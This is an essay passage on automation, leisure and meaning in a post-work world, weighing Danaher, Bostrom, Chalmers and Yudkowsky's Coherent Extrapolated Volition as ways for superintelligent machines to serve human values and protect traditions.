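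Danaher hopes that machines will take over work, by which he means anything people do for pay. He accepts that many people enjoy their jobs, but he thinks the system as a whole is bad and getting worse. It makes sense for each person to take a job and compete to keep it, but when everyone does so, they end up with insecure employment, bosses with arbitrary power, and evenings spent trying to become more employable.

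The fact that people still work a lot despite being much richer does not show that they prefer work to leisure. Bostrom recalls that nearly a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would by now be so rich that they would hardly need to work. By Bostrom's rough estimate, they work only about 25% less than people did then, and they have spent much of their extra wealth on trying to outdo one another. If they are caught in a competition of the kind Danaher describes, they may want much more leisure than any of them could take alone without falling behind.

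Danaher sees a difficulty in his proposal. Machines good enough to do the jobs people dislike would also replace scientists and people who relieve suffering, many of whom would miss the work. He suggests that everyone withdraw into games, crafts, family and friendship. A furniture-maker who no longer had to sell anything could spend as long on a chair as she liked. He thinks people might even have a duty to leave serious work to machines. If driverless cars were much safer, it would be wrong to insist on driving yourself, and the same would be true of surgery. But he does not welcome every kind of automation, and in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he warns that it could make people passive recipients of benefits instead of active agents.

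The philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty, interviewed in Farsight's *Why We Shouldn't Wish Work Away*, argues that people need work partly because it binds communities together. Danaher expects people without jobs to have more time for one another. They would, but jobs also make people cooperate with others they would never have chosen as friends. Singing in a choir or organising a village festival does this too, so traditions might become more important to communities if jobs disappeared.

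Bostrom concedes that life in the world he describes might have less meaning. According to Thaddeus Metz, a leading philosopher of meaning in life, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people could not do if their efforts were entirely redundant. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good should not be enough. Hammerton finds this view plausible but objects that Bostrom neither defends it systematically against its rivals nor explains how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure. That choice would be easy for someone who is now hungry or in pain, and is difficult mainly for people whose lives already go well.

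### Who would choose such a world

Bostrom thinks that if things go well, somebody will have to decide what kind of future people want, and he hopes his book will help them prepare. Few people would choose the world he describes if they saw it all at once. He remarks that today's world without childhood leukaemia seems simply better, but that after enough such improvements the result no longer looks attractive. People might therefore reach that world through a series of welcome changes without ever choosing it. That may be why he would rather ask "What is the optimal trajectory?", as The Independent quotes him.

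People would not all have to live the same way. Alexander's favorite idea in the book is a zone where the machines do not operate, so a climber who fell into a crevasse could die. He wonders what should happen if the dying climber begged for rescue, and whether there could also be farms where people went hungry if the corn failed. The farmers would have real needs again, but if they could leave whenever they liked, their hardship would be voluntary, much like a golfer's. If they could not leave, raising children there would be cruel.

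### Whether shared values would be enough

No machine, however capable, can satisfy values that conflict. This limits a reason Chalmers gave for optimism about choices like these, which is that superintelligent machines that shared people's values would presumably be able to make the outcome fit them. His claim is plausible for a value like health. But in Bostrom's example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world, one will be disappointed however rich they both become. The same is true of two mathematicians who each want to be the first to prove a theorem. One person's wishes can also conflict. A nurse may want her patients to be well and also want them to need her, and machines that cured everybody would satisfy only the first wish.

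Other values limit what the machines may do. If people value finding something out for themselves, a machine that shares this value should withhold the answer unless somebody needs it. If they value a ritual that only people can perform, it can free up their time and leave the ritual to them. A machine that shared human values would therefore sometimes do much less than it could, which might not suit a company that charged for its services.

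Chalmers also warned that machines might fulfil people's values by changing them. People who no longer cared about the old traditions would have no unfulfilled wishes about them. To rule this out, the builders would have to decide whether the machines should follow people's current values or their future ones.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the safety of superintelligent AI, argues that the first superintelligence should be guided by what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not really help him. Under his proposal, the superintelligence would act where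 there is agreement in what people would want under these conditions, and leave their options open where it can't predict what they would decide.

Fred's case is easy because he would change his mind as soon as he saw the diamond. Yudkowsky says this wish is a short distance from Fred's present self. At a medium distance, Fred would need a long education before he agreed, and at a long distance he would find his own improved wishes incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks ordinary people trying to help a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily accept. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says his most painful memories are of times "when other people thought they knew better than me".

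Another post, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a mathematical simulation will turn out. If knowing more would turn the hunter into someone like the scientist, it is hard to see why the scientist's wishes should decide how the hunter lives. If someone in 1865 had worked out what the young Plenty Coups would want if he knew everything a modern professor knows, counting coups might well not have been included, and the young Plenty Coups would have had good reason to ignore the result.

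Yudkowsky offers a partial solution. In his draft rules, a wish that people would have only after changing a great deal counts more as a reason to prevent something than as a reason to make it happen. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that may be no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The rule suits traditions well. If there is a fair chance that wiser people would treasure the Karuk language, the machines should help prevent its disappearance, but they should not make anybody speak it. In the same essay, however, Yudkowsky comes to regard these rules as optional, so they would not guarantee a tradition's protection.

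Yudkowsky would count everyone alive when the system starts, and let their improved selves decide whether to include chimpanzees. The programmers would get no extra votes. This is much fairer than leaving the choice to whichever company builds the machine, but small communities would still have little influence. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Karuk's speakers are a tiny fraction of 1%, so even their strongest wishes would carry little weight. They would be safe if nobody else objected to what they did, but Yudkowsky admits that his proposal does not rule out an oppressive majority. He refuses to add a list of rights because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten wrong.

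He also asks, "should the past have a veto over the future?" Much about America in 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800, and he thinks interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists. If they had been able to make their values permanent, they would have made that prejudice permanent too. This is a strong argument against judging the world after an intelligence explosion only by the values people held before it. The values people hold afterwards are no more reliable as a final standard, since the machines may have shaped them.

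Yudkowsky's proposal avoids both extremes by starting from people's present values and following the changes they would want to make. But the result may depend on how those changes unfold. He expects that different possible future versions of Fred, all well educated, would design different AIs. He considers a safeguard called a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only accept or reject it. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it would also let one present-day person veto the outcome.

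Yudkowsky guesses that people who knew more would want the machine to give civilisation emergency first aid, but not to do humanity's work or decide its future. If he is right, they would not choose Bostrom's world, or at least not straight away. They might have the machines end disease and hunger but leave much of the rest alone. Someone who wanted a house would then have to build it or find a neighbour to help, because the machines would refuse. Unlike the builder in Suits's story, people who made this choice knowingly could admit that the machines' houses were better. But they would owe an explanation to anyone who only wanted somewhere to live.
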